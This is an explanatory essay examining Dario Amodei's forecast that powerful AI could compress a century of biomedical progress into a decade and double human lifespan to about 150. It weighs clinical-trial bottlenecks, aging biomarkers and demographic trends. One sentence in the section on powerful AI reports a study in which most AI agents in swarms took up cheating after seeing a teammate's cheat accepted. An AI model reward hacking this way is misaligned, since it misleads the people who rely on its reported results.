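# Dario Amodei's prediction that powerful AI could double the human lifespan to about 150 years

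## What Amodei predicted and on what conditions

In October 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that sufficiently capable AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He listed a doubling of the human lifespan, to about 150 years, among the results. The forecast appeared in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), a long essay on his personal website about what the world might look like if AI development goes well. It depends on two independent claims. The first is that AI can make biological research roughly ten times faster, and the second is that a century of research at the ordinary human pace would let people live about twice as long.

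Amodei has worked in both biology and neuroscience, and writes that he built probes for studying small groups of neurons. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, he was a senior research scientist at Google Brain and then vice president of research at OpenAI, where he helped develop the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. CBS News reports in *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* that he left OpenAI with six colleagues, including his sister Daniela, to start Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic sells the Claude models, so Amodei has a commercial stake in what people expect of AI. He acknowledges this in the essay, writing that he had previously talked more about AI's risks than its benefits partly because he feared sounding like a propagandist.

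Amodei writes that the essay consists of guesses, any of which could easily be wrong, and that he used no rigorous method to compile his list of medical advances. But he also calls the speed-up his "basic prediction" and says he means his predictions earnestly, so the essay is more than a thought experiment.

### Powerful AI and the start of the clock

The 5 to 10 years start when what Amodei calls powerful AI arrives, not in October 2024. He prefers the term "powerful AI" to "artificial general intelligence", which he finds imprecise and too closely associated with science fiction. He thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer, and for the essay he assumed it would come reasonably soon. The models of December 2026 meet only some of the six parts of his definition.

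The intelligence condition requires a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. Amodei's examples are proving unsolved theorems, writing extremely good novels and producing difficult codebases from scratch. AI has done the first of these. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question about how well computers can approximate the answers to hard problems, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (October 2026) described in *The Mathocalypse*. The following month Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s, according to Aaronson (November 2026) in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. AI has been less successful at original research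 in messier fields. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, the research group Epoch AI (October 2026) asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. One achieved 15% of the human method's gain and the other 2%.

Powerful AI must also have every interface available to a person working at a computer (text, audio, video, mouse and keyboard, the internet) and use them more skillfully than the most capable humans. Models have these interfaces, but their skill with them is uneven. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., November 2026) tested 18 models on questions that people find easy, and failures of visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

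Amodei also wants a system that can work autonomously on a task lasting hours, days or weeks and finish it as a good employee would, asking questions where necessary. The evaluation group METR measures something close to this with its "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on AI's risks published in January 2026, Amodei (2026) cited a METR figure of about four hours for the model Claude Opus 4.5. By November the best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, as METR (November 2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. That is more than three working days, but the evidence does not yet extend to tasks lasting weeks. The tasks also had checkable answers, and a model that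 fails half of them is not yet a dependable employee.

Amodei's definition of powerful AI requires the ability to operate existing laboratory equipment, robots and other tools through a computer, but not a body. Proofs and software tests provide little evidence of this ability, which is an awkward gap for a forecast about biology.

The last two parts require that the computers used to train the model can run millions of copies of it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed, and that the copies can pursue separate tasks or collaborate as people do. Amodei considered the speed roughly achieved in 2024, when a model could read a page in a couple of seconds. He tied the millions of copies to the computing clusters that companies were projected to have by about 2027. Collaboration is the weaker point. Sumer Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent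 Swarms* (November 2026) found, in experiments with about 20,000 AI agents, that 94% of agents that rarely cheated alone cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

Amodei summarizes his definition of powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". A commentary from early 2026, *Dario Amodei, The Adolescence of Technology*, still counted superior intelligence, long autonomous work and the coordination of many copies as significant obstacles. The mathematical results have since made part of that assessment out of date, but on the public evidence, AI does not yet meet the full definition. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated, using ratings from its own models, that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August under human supervision, up from below 1% in February. The rise was very fast, but humans still led most of the work, which also suggests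 that the definition is unmet.

Experts disagree about when powerful AI will arrive. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei held to his expectation of Nobel-level systems by 2026 or 2027, while Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by the end of the decade, according to Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026). In an essay published that month, Amodei acknowledged that powerful AI might be one to two years away or considerably further off. His five-to-ten-year window would end between 2031 and 2036 if powerful AI arrives at the end of 2026, or between 2035 and 2040 if it arrives at the end of 2030.

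### What would double

Amodei uses the term "compressed 21st century" for the idea that powerful AI could bring about, within a few years of its arrival, all the biological and medical progress that people would have made in the whole century. Nobody knows how to forecast what such an AI would discover, so he bases his list of advances on what human biologists might do by 2100. The list includes preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious disease, cutting cancer cases and deaths by 95% or more, preventing Alzheimer's disease and, last, doubling the human lifespan.

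Amodei argues that because life expectancy nearly doubled in the 20th century, from about 40 years to about 75, a second doubling to 150 would be "on trend". He concedes that slowing aging will take different methods from those that prevented early deaths, mostly in childhood, but says in a footnote that he is deliberately setting that difference aside to focus on the statistical trend. He adds that some drugs already raise the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50%, and that some turtles live 200 years. He guesses that researchers most need a reliable biomarker of aging, a measurement that shows how far a body has aged without a wait of decades for illness or death. Once lifespan reaches 150, he thinks humanity might attain "escape velocity", with medicine adding years faster than people use them up, though he sees no guarantee that biology permits it.

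The argument depends on a full century of progress. The low end of Amodei's range for the speed-up is 50 years of progress, and a trend that doubles life expectancy in 100 years would multiply it by only about 1.4 in 50, from 75 to about 106.

"Lifespan" can mean at least three things, and the forecast changes a good deal depending on which is meant. Life expectancy is the average age at death implied by a set of death rates, usually counted from birth. It can rise steeply when fewer infants die, even if the oldest people live no longer than before. Maximum lifespan is the greatest age that members of a species reach, and the human record is 122. Healthy lifespan counts only the years without serious disease or disability.

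Amodei's heading refers to doubling "the human lifespan", but his figure of 150 is twice a life expectancy of 75, while his supporting evidence about rats and turtles concerns maximum lifespan. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The personal implications of AGI realism* objected on this point, arguing that there has so far been no progress in extending the human maximum. Amodei does not mention healthy lifespan by name in the passage, but his list also includes eliminating most cancer and preventing Alzheimer's, which implies that he expects the added years to be mostly good ones.

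The wording therefore best supports a life expectancy of 150, which is also the hardest version to achieve. The typical person would live 28 years longer than the longest-lived person on record, and the maximum would have to rise well beyond 150. If 150 were only the new maximum, the average person might still die at 90.

This reading also explains a footnote that most retellings leave out, in which Amodei warns that we may not know within the 5 to 10 years whether lifespan has doubled. Even a person who was 122 when powerful AI arrived would be only 132 ten years later, so nobody could have turned 150. Statisticians could calculate a new life expectancy from that year's death rates, but they would have to extrapolate because there would be no deaths at 140 to count. At most, researchers could have treatments by then that they had good reason to believe would let people live to 150.

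### How the claim changed in the retelling

Amodei repeated the forecast on 23 January 2025, on a panel at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Gizmodo quoted him at length in *Anthropic CEO Hilariously Claims AI Will Double Human Lifespans Within a Decade*. He guessed that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027, and that areas like biology could then make 100 years of progress in five or ten, "if we really get this AI stuff right". He called a doubling of lifespan from a century of human research "not at all crazy", and said that with AI "we may be able to get that in five to ten years". He kept the essay's conditions and, if anything, sounded less confident, since "not at all crazy" means only that the idea shouldn't be dismissed, which is a weaker claim than the essay's "on trend".

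The coverage left out much of this. Gizmodo's headline and opening paragraph reported that Amodei claimed lifespans would double within a decade, without mentioning the two or three years he had allowed for the enabling technology to arrive. TechSpot likewise wrote that he claimed AI would help double lifespans within five to ten years. The World Economic Forum (2025) left out lifespan but broadened the prediction from areas like biology to human progress in science generally.

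In Davos that same week, Amodei also spoke with Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of *The Economist*. Zurich Insurance, which sponsored the session, listed "living to 150" among the topics in *Dario Amodei in conversation with Zanny Minton Beddoes* (2025). A widely shared line from this interview has Amodei betting "even odds" (50%) on a lifespan of 150 by 2037, but the attribution is weak. The line is the heading of *I would bet even odds*, an online page of notes, where it links to a post on X by the account tsarnick. In the notes' more cautious paraphrase, human research alone might raise life expectancy to about 140 over the next 100 years, and if advanced AI exists by about 2027, it is "possible" that people will live to 140 or 150 by 2037. The paraphrase gives no probability, and Amodei gave none for the doubling in his essay. Without a transcript that contains the phrase, it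 is safer to treat "even odds" as someone's caption than as his forecast. The paraphrase does support reading the prediction as a claim about life expectancy.

In November 2025, the CBS programme *60 Minutes* brought the idea to a much larger audience. According to CBS News's written account, Amodei thinks AI might help cure most cancers, prevent Alzheimer's and perhaps double the human lifespan. In the passage it quoted, he asked whether AI systems good enough to collaborate with top researchers could bring "10 times the rate of progress", and did not mention lifespan. Those systems are also less capable than the AI in his 2024 essay, which surpasses Nobel laureates and directs the research itself.

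In September 2026 Amodei changed the condition again. *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (Mion, 2026) reports that he was commenting on Claude's discovery of a molecular machine that may be a new gene-editing mechanism. He wrote that curing most diseases in the next 5 to 10 years sounds hard but could happen if people apply AI at every stage of biomedical research, according to *Anthropic CEO：AI有望在未来10年内“治愈大多数疾病”* (2026) from the Chinese news outlet 界面新闻 (Jiemian). The stated condition was now wide adoption of AI instead of powerful AI, and the 5 to 10 years were counted from 2026. That period ends between 2031 and 2036, the same dates the 2024 essay gives for an "aggressive" timeline, so the newer forecast makes sense only if powerful AI is already here or very close.

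By November, Amodei was calling cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade" in a video for investors in Anthropic's stock-market listing (transcribed in *Disease relics*, Reece 2026). His remarks after the company's Nasdaq debut later that month were closer to his original prediction. According to Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?*, he said that sufficiently powerful AI, working alongside people, could compress a century of scientific and medical progress into a decade. "At this point, all we have are early results," he added, and experiments and clinical trials would still take time.

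## Whether AI could speed up biology tenfold

Amodei starts his case for a tenfold speed-up with the marginal returns to intelligence, a concept he adapts from economics. It describes how much faster a task gets done with more or better thinking when everything else stays fixed. He gives the analogy of an air force, which needs both planes and pilots and gains little from more pilots once it has run out of planes.

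Amodei concedes that factors other than intelligence often limit progress in biology. The main ones he lists are data, the speed of the physical world and the complexity of living things, and he says human rules add delay once clinical trials begin. Cells can take days or weeks to grow, animal experiments take months, and human studies take years or decades. Biological data is plentiful but of poor quality. For example, the protein measurements Amodei once collected did not show which type of cell a protein had come from.

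In Amodei's view, powerful AI would be a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, directs robots or human staff to run them, much as the head of a laboratory directs graduate students, and invents new ways to measure things. Many biologists conclude that AI can analyze their data but cannot produce more or better data. Amodei thinks they are picturing the wrong kind of AI, because a virtual biologist would also work on the shortage of good data.

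### Is talent the scarce input?

Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are tools, such as genome sequencing, the gene-editing technique CRISPR, and CAR-T, which reprograms a patient's immune cells to attack cancer. He thinks a much larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

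He gives three reasons. A tiny number of researchers make most of the discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that their success comes from skill. Many discoveries could have come years earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes. Successful projects are often cheap afterthoughts, which suggests that money is not the main constraint.

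These reasons are suggestive, but the patterns behind them have other explanations. Successful scientists attract the best students and equipment, so repeated success does not measure skill alone. The CRISPR delay was partly due to a lack of data. Biologists recognized the odd bacterial sequences as records of past infections only in 2005, when they could compare them with databases of viral DNA. Low-budget successes are also weak evidence without a count of the low-budget failures. AlphaFold, the protein-structure system that Amodei cites as a proof of principle, is similarly ambiguous, because it outperformed decades of careful physical modeling but learned from structures that experimenters had spent half a century collecting.

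Ten major discoveries a year would add up to 50 to 100 in 5 to 10 years, which matches the forecast. But if those discoveries drive only half of progress and the other half continues at its old pace, overall progress would be only 5.5 times as fast. Amodei avoids this problem by assuming that everything else in biology and medicine mostly follows from the big discoveries, but it may follow slowly. Researchers showed in 2012 that CRISPR could cut DNA at a chosen place, and regulators didn't approve the first treatment based on it until late 2023.

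Amodei predicts a tenfold speed-up rather than a hundredfold one because some discoveries depend on earlier ones and experiments take time. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which would be at least a hundredfold speed-up, but very skeptical of 100 years of progress in one. He thinks a series of experiments that build on each other takes some minimum amount of time, but he is much less sure that there is a limit to how many such series can run at once.

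### What the slowest step allows

A formula known in computing as Amdahl's law gives the effect of speeding up only part of a job:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part AI speeds up, s is how many times faster that part becomes, and S is how many times faster the whole job becomes.

Suppose a drug program takes ten years, four for discovery and six for clinical trials. If AI makes discovery ten times faster, the program still takes 6.4 years, a speed-up of about 1.6 times. Even if discovery took no time, the speed-up would be only about 1.7 times. For a tenfold speed-up, the whole program would have to take one year, so the trials would have to be shorter too.

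Amodei answers that biology can run many projects in parallel. Throughput, the number of projects that finish each year, can rise even if latency, the time one project takes, hardly changes. A hundred ten-year programs produce about ten results a year, and a thousand produce about a hundred. But the extra results start to arrive only when the first extra program finishes. With a latency of 6.4 years, no new program would finish within a five-year window, and a ten-year window would be too short to complete a second attempt that used lessons from the first.

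The forecast therefore also needs faster trials. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and measuring a small benefit takes a huge study. Drugs that work very well move faster, he says, citing the mRNA vaccines for COVID, which regulators cleared in nine months. He thinks two would have been enough. He expects delays of about one year for a good drug. If discovery took 0.4 years and trials took one year, the ten-year program would take 1.4 years, about one-seventh as long. That would leave time for three to seven rounds in a row, enough for the "few tries" he thinks a treatment needs.

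But COVID was an unusually easy disease to run a trial on, because infections were so common that Pfizer's trial of about 43,000 people recorded the 170 cases it needed within months. Ruxandra Teslo argues in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026) that Amodei confuses a drug's chance of success with the speed of its trial. Her example is osteoporosis, which weakens the bones. Experiments on rats predict the effects of drugs for it so well that 83.7% of final-stage trials succeed, against about 57.8% for all diseases. But fractures are rare, so these trials still enroll 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years. They cost $500 million to $1 billion, and only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development.

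Amodei could reply that a drug that prevented nearly every fracture would need a smaller trial. Better drugs would also fail less often. About 90% of the drugs that enter trials fail, so raising the success rate from 10% to 50% would yield five times as many drugs from the same number of trials, even if the trials ran no faster. Teslo doubts that AI can raise the rate that much without far more human data, since most AI systems for drug development are trained on data from cells and animals. Collecting human data requires more early trials, which also take time. Regulation causes some of this delay, though. Industry leaders told Teslo that early trials start about twice as fast in Australia, where most need approval from an ethics committee but not from the regulator.

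### Slow experiments and weak links

In *Levers for Biological Progress* (2024), Niko McCarty, a founding editor of Asimov Press, responded to Amodei by examining what slows laboratory research on cells. Copying a piece of DNA and inserting it into cells, which nearly all molecular biology requires, takes up to a week. Human cells divide only about once a day. Experiments also fail for reasons that are hard to spot from a computer. McCarty quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory took six months to discover that a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket was spoiling one of its projects.

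Cost limits how many ideas biologists can test. The price of making DNA fell from about $20 per letter in 2000 to about $0.10, but it has been flat or rising since 2020. A protein of 1,000 amino acids needs 3,000 letters of DNA, which cost about $300. If an AI designed a million such proteins, the DNA to test them all would cost about $300 million.

McCarty's other concern is missing data. Biologists cannot reliably predict whether a plant gene will produce a working protein in the bacterium *E. coli*, and they do not know what hundreds of *E. coli*'s own genes do. When researchers deleted a gene called Akt1 from mice, about 40% of the animals died as newborns and the rest seemed normal. It is hard to see how anyone could have worked out that result without doing the experiment.

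But McCarty does not rule out the speed-up. He suggests replacing *E. coli*, which divides every 20 minutes, with a marsh bacterium that divides every 9.4 minutes, and he describes a project to map the wiring of a mouse's brain for under $100 million instead of $10 billion. Amodei expects powerful AI to invent tools like these. The two disagree mainly about what comes first. McCarty thinks biologists need better experiments and data before AI can be fully useful to them, while Amodei assumes that AI will improve the experiments.

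Funding and recruitment cause other delays that have little to do with technique. Blekhman notes in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that a successful grant application takes 12 to 18 months and that recruiting people for a clinical study takes years.

Economists make a general version of this argument. Tyler Cowen told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that as intelligence becomes abundant, other constraints limit progress more and additional intelligence is worth less. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025), Cowen added that inefficient and government-subsidized sectors, which make up a large part of the economy, will be slow to use AI well. Charles Jones, in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls the slow steps "weak links". A desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than one from the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive, because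 a person still has to decide what to compute. In his view, the large gains come only after AI has taken over the vast majority of the weak links. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* applies the point to research. If a discovery requires both summarizing papers and pipetting fluids, pipetting still limits the pace after the summaries are automated.

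How much weak links matter depends on how soon AI can replace them. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, modeled their effect on the American economy. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports that one of their projections has output only 4% higher by 2040. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by then. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, expects earlier automation and so predicts at least 30%. These forecasts cover the whole economy, including services such as haircuts, so a single science could move much faster, although medicine has many weak links.

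Some critics think Amodei is too cautious. Commenters on a copy of his essay on GreaterWrong, a mirror of the forum LessWrong, objected that he assumes AI will stop improving once it is slightly better than the best humans. They thought so much additional thinking would probably find ways around the bottlenecks he describes, and one suggested that humanlike robots could speed up experiments at least tenfold. In a footnote, Amodei agrees that AI will probably build better AI, but he expects factors other than intelligence to limit what it can do. Robots could replace slow manual work in the lab, but they would not make a patient's disease progress any faster.

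### What AI has done in laboratories and trials so far

The few direct measurements involve AI well short of Amodei's definition. In December 2025, OpenAI and the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio reported an experiment in which GPT-5 redesigned a standard procedure for copying DNA. People carried out its instructions and gave it the results, and over several rounds it found a version that produced 79 times as many correct copies from the same amount of DNA. This is good evidence for Amodei's idea of AI as a virtual biologist, but the gain was in yield rather than speed, and the bacteria still needed time to grow.

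*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a less encouraging result. In this randomized trial, run in the summer of 2025, 153 beginners attempted a series of laboratory tasks with help from either AI models or only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core tasks, which is not a meaningful difference. Results from beginners using 2025 models are a poor guide to what experts could do with powerful AI, but they do show that good answers from a model may not lead to successful laboratory work.

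Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein that its drug rentosertib targets and to design the molecule. In 2025, Xu and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* on a trial of the drug in 71 patients with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a deadly scarring of the lungs. After 12 weeks, the amount of air that patients could breathe out had risen by an average of 98 milliliters in the group on the highest dose and fallen by 20 milliliters in the placebo group. Each group had only about 18 people, so the benefit needs confirmation in a larger trial. Insilico went from target to candidate drug in about 18 months, but then needed about three years to get from the first human dose to these early results, which fits the bottleneck formula well.

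Work on aging itself is at an earlier stage. FoundMyFitness's *Why AI Could Add Decades to Your Lifespan*, an interview with the immunologist Derya Unutmaz, cites AI-designed proteins that improved markers of cellular reprogramming, which returns adult cells to a more youthful state. Those results come from cells in a laboratory, and nobody knows yet whether they will lead to a treatment.

### Testing a drug against aging

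Amodei's argument that strong drugs pass trials quickly is weakest for aging. An adult's yearly risk of death doubles about every eight years, a pattern called the Gompertz law, and a drug that slowed aging would make that risk climb more slowly. Suppose a drug halved the rate of aging in 70-year-olds with a 2% yearly risk of death, so that their risk doubled every 16 years. In a trial that gave 10,000 people the drug and 10,000 a placebo, about 202 people on the drug and 207 on the placebo would die in the first year, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance. After five years the totals would be about 1,060 and 1,180, a difference just large enough to detect. A single trial of even such a strong drug could therefore take up at least half of Amodei's window. A drug that reversed existing damage would show its effect sooner.

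This is why Amodei considers a biomarker of aging so important, since it could show within months whether a treatment was working. He adds that it must be "non-Goodhart-able". Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it their target.

The best-known candidates are epigenetic clocks. Small chemical tags called methyl groups attach to DNA at many sites, and the share of DNA copies with a tag at a given site changes with age. To build a clock, researchers measure many sites in a large number of people and fit an equation, which in its simplest form is:

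predicted age = b₀ + b₁m₁ + b₂m₂ + …

Each m is the tagged share at one site, and each b is the weight that gives the best predictions. The early clocks predicted calendar age. A clock that did this perfectly would give the same result for every 50-year-old, so it couldn't show which of them were aging faster. Researchers therefore trained later clocks on deaths or on the pace of physical decline.

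An ageing clock can predict death well and still be a bad test of a drug. *Biomarkers, Ageing Clocks and the Design of Longevity Trials* gives the example of grey hair, which predicts mortality even though dyeing it has no effect on mortality. A trial needs a surrogate endpoint, a marker whose change under treatment reliably predicts a change in the real outcome. Cardiologists learned the difference around 1990 from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. Irregular heartbeats predicted death after a heart attack, and the trial's drugs suppressed them, but 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

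AI could make this problem worse. If it searched millions of molecules for the ones that turned a clock back furthest, it would find some that slowed aging and others that only shifted the tags. It would find more molecules that only shifted the tags as it searched harder.

Validation of aging clocks is at an early stage. Fight Aging!'s *An Overview of the Clinical Data for DNA Methylation Based Aging Clocks* presents an analysis that used 51 human studies of possible longevity treatments to examine whether the clocks respond to treatment at all. Researchers need to establish this before they can test whether a response means longer life. *Comparing the Responsiveness of Epigenetic Aging Biomarkers*, an article on the same analysis, concludes that the clocks are not yet validated well enough to serve as endpoints in longevity trials. Different clocks can also give different results. In CALERIE,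 a trial of long-term calorie restriction, one clock built to measure the pace of aging showed a small slowing, while other clocks showed none.

To validate a surrogate, researchers need trials that recorded both how the marker changed and how long people then lived or stayed healthy. According to Teslo, qualifying bone density as a surrogate for fractures took 12 years, mostly because companies held the trial data separately, funding was weak and the regulatory process was slow. AI and better rules might shorten that. But osteoporosis researchers already had drugs that worked, and nobody has yet shown that any drug slows human aging as a whole. Stored blood from old trials with long follow-up could help, though only for the treatments those trials tested.

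Even a validated biomarker would not remove the doubt Amodei concedes in his footnote. It might show after a few years that treated people were aging at half the normal rate, but researchers would still have to assume that the treatment would keep working for many more decades, in people older than any they had studied.

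## Whether a century of progress would bring a lifespan of 150

By Amodei's figures, life expectancy rose by 35 years in the 20th century, from about 40 to about 75. If powerful AI delivered a century of progress in biology in a decade, and life expectancy rose by another 35 years, it would reach about 110. If it instead rose by the same ratio, 75/40, it would reach about 141. Both figures are below the 150 that doubling 75 would give.

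Historical gains in life expectancy fit a steady addition of years better than repeated doubling. In *Demographic Perspectives on the Rise of Longevity*, Vaupel, Villavicencio and Bergeron-Boucher (2020) tracked women's life expectancy in whichever country had the highest figure each year. It rose almost linearly, by just under 2.5 years per decade, from 46 in Sweden in 1840 to 87 in Japan in 2016. Another century at 2.5 years per decade would raise the record to about 112. Reaching 150 would take about 250 years, so AI would have to make progress 25 times faster to reach it in ten years.

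### Where the past gains came from

Fewer deaths in childhood explain much, but not all, of the past rise in life expectancy. In England and Wales in 1841, life expectancy at birth was about 41, but a five-year-old could expect to reach 55. Today a five-year-old can expect to reach 82, according to figures from Max Roser of Our World in Data in Fight Aging!'s *Historical Gains in Life Expectancy Occurred at All Ages* (2021). That is a gain of 27 years, compared with about 40 for a newborn. The expected age at death of a 50-year-old rose much less, from 71 to 83.

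*Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) breaks down gains in life expectancy by age. Among Swiss people born between 1900 and 1938, life expectancy rose by an average of 0.52 years with each birth year. Lower mortality under age five contributed 0.24 years of that gain, and lower mortality after 60 contributed only 0.11.

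After 1950, falling death rates in old age became more important to gains in life expectancy. Vaupel and colleagues report that an 85-year-old Swedish woman's chance of dying within the year fell from 17% in 1950 to 7% in 2018. A 70-year-old Frenchwoman in 2016 had the same risk of death as a 59-year-old half a century earlier.

This shift supports Amodei's reply to the objection that slowing aging is unlike preventing childhood deaths. He argues that smooth trends in anything complex are the sum of very different components, so human science would probably have found some way to continue this one. The record did keep rising at much the same pace while the main source of gains moved from infants to pensioners. Vaupel and colleagues add that forecasters who assumed a ceiling have repeatedly guessed too low. But Amodei's argument supports a continuation of the straight-line trend, which leads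 to 112 rather than 150.

Both kinds of progress also let more people reach ages that a few people had always reached. The maximum lifespan has risen much less. Jeanne Calment of France died in 1997 at 122, and nobody has broken her record. Vaupel and colleagues calculate that the age of the world's oldest person has risen by about 0.12 years per year, a rate that would add only 12 years in a century.

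Calment's long-standing record does not prove a fixed limit, since an earlier record lasted 52 years. *Regularities in human mortality after age 105* presents data from several countries in which the risk of death does not climb rapidly after 105. Other studies put the risk at roughly 50% a year at those ages. Even so, a person of 110 facing a 50% risk every year would have about a one in a trillion chance of reaching 150.

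### The slowdown since 1990

S. Jay Olshansky, a public health researcher at the University of Illinois Chicago, predicted in 1990 that gains in life expectancy would shrink and that the average was highly unlikely to exceed 85. In October 2024, he and three colleagues published *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* in *Nature Aging*. They examined death rates from 1990 to 2019 in Australia, France, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, Hong Kong and the United States to see whether life expectancy was still rising by about three years per decade, the pace they called radical life extension.

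Growth in life expectancy was slowing almost everywhere except South Korea and Hong Kong, according to Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*. The average gain fell from about 2.5 years per decade in 1990 to 1.5 in the 2010s, and preventing every death before age 50 would add at most another 1.5 years, as ABC News' *Don't expect human life expectancy to grow much more, researcher says* reports. Olshansky's team calculated that at current death rates, an average of 5.1% of women and 1.8% of men born recently would reach 100. Even in Hong Kong, the figures were only 12.8% and 4.4%. A life expectancy of 110 would require cures for most of today's major causes of death.

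Olshansky concluded that radical life extension is implausible unless medicine can slow aging itself. He calls the limit "a glass ceiling, not a brick wall" in the University of Illinois Chicago's *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing*. Since Amodei expects AI to produce treatments that slow aging, the study undermines his use of the trend more than the forecast itself.

Several aging researchers object on these grounds. In *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, Aubrey de Grey, who heads a foundation that works on reversing aging, accepts that longevity will rise by a decade at most without breakthroughs, but complains that the study gave no basis for calling those breakthroughs implausible. William Mair, who studies the biology of aging at Harvard, argues in *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 2024) that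 the data cannot show whether treatments meant to slow aging would work, because nobody was using them between 1990 and 2019.

Other researchers held views closer to Olshansky's. The geneticist Jan Vijg told Scientific American that there was no evidence that survival to 100 would become common soon. Matt Kaeberlein, another aging researcher, thinks that without treatments for aging, the longest-lived people would reach 120 to 130 and the average person perhaps 100.

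Steven Austad, a biologist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, bet Olshansky in 2000 that the first person to reach 150 had already been born. He is still optimistic, but both men agree that he can win only if there is a breakthrough against aging, probably by the middle of this century. Austad's bet is also far more modest than Amodei's forecast, because it requires only one person to reach 150, and not until about 2150.

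Demographers disagree about how general the slowdown is. In *Optimistic versus pessimistic scenarios for future life expectancy* (2024), Dmitri Jdanov and Domantas Jasilionis replied to Olshansky that forecasters should look at the groups within countries that are doing best. Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues examined 450 regions of Western Europe in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (2026). In the bottom tenth of regions, men's life expectancy rose by 129 days a year in the 1990s but only 59 in the 2010s. In the top tenth, the yearly gain fell much less, from 90 days to 77 for men and from 60 to 44 for women. This is good evidence that life expectancy in the leading regions has not reached a limit. But at their 2010s rates, a century would add about 21 years for men and 12 for women.

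The newest forecasts by year of birth show slower gains. Ordinary life expectancy combines the death rates of people of all ages in a single year, so a bad year can distort it. Andrade and colleagues instead used six methods to forecast how long people born between 1939 and 2000 in 23 rich countries will live. In the leading countries, life expectancy had risen by 0.46 years per birth year among people born from 1900 to 1938. At that pace, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. The six methods forecast gains of only 0.22 to 0.29 years per birth year, and none forecast an average of 100 for any group born by 2000.

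When the researchers tested the methods on earlier generations, some underestimated how long people would live, but not by enough to explain the slowdown. More than half of the slowdown came from ages under five, because so few young children now die that there is little room for improvement. Doubling the forecast improvement in death rates did not restore the old pace. The researchers accept that a medical breakthrough could make their forecasts wrong.

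### How much aging would have to slow

The Gompertz law shows how large that breakthrough would have to be. As a formula, it is:

yearly risk of death at age x = a · exp(bx)

Here a sets the overall level of the risk of death and b sets how fast it rises. With b = 0.09 the risk doubles every 7.7 years, and with a = 0.000041 life expectancy is about 79. Real data follow this pattern fairly well. *Abridged Life Tables for Japan, 2024* gives men a yearly risk of 15% at age 90 and 30% at 97.

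Medicine can lower the parameter a by curing diseases. Dividing the risk of death at every age by k raises life expectancy by about ln(k)/b years, so halving the risk adds about 8 years. A complete cure for cancer in a rich country would remove roughly a quarter of the risk at every age, which adds only about 3 years. Olshansky compares this to a game of Whac-a-Mole, in which a person who survives one disease soon gets another.

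To add the 71 years between 79 and 150, k would have to be exp(0.09 × 71), or about 600. An 80-year-old would then be about as unlikely to die in a given year as a ten-year-old is now.

Lowering b, which means slowing aging, is far more powerful. If b fell to about 0.042 from birth, the risk would double every 16.5 years and life expectancy would be about 150 with no change in a. But people who are already old have built up a high risk, and slower aging does not remove it. The same formula gives these results for a person who is 60 when treatment begins:

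| Treatment at age 60 | Expected age at death |
|---|---|
| None | 82 |
| Aging slowed to b = 0.042 | 94 |
| Risk reset to that of a 30-year-old, then normal aging | 109 |
| Risk reset to that of a 30-year-old, then slower aging | 148 |

To reach 150, people already in later life would need both slower aging and treatments that repaired decades of damage. Slower aging might be enough for today's newborns, but they would not turn 150 until the late 22nd century.

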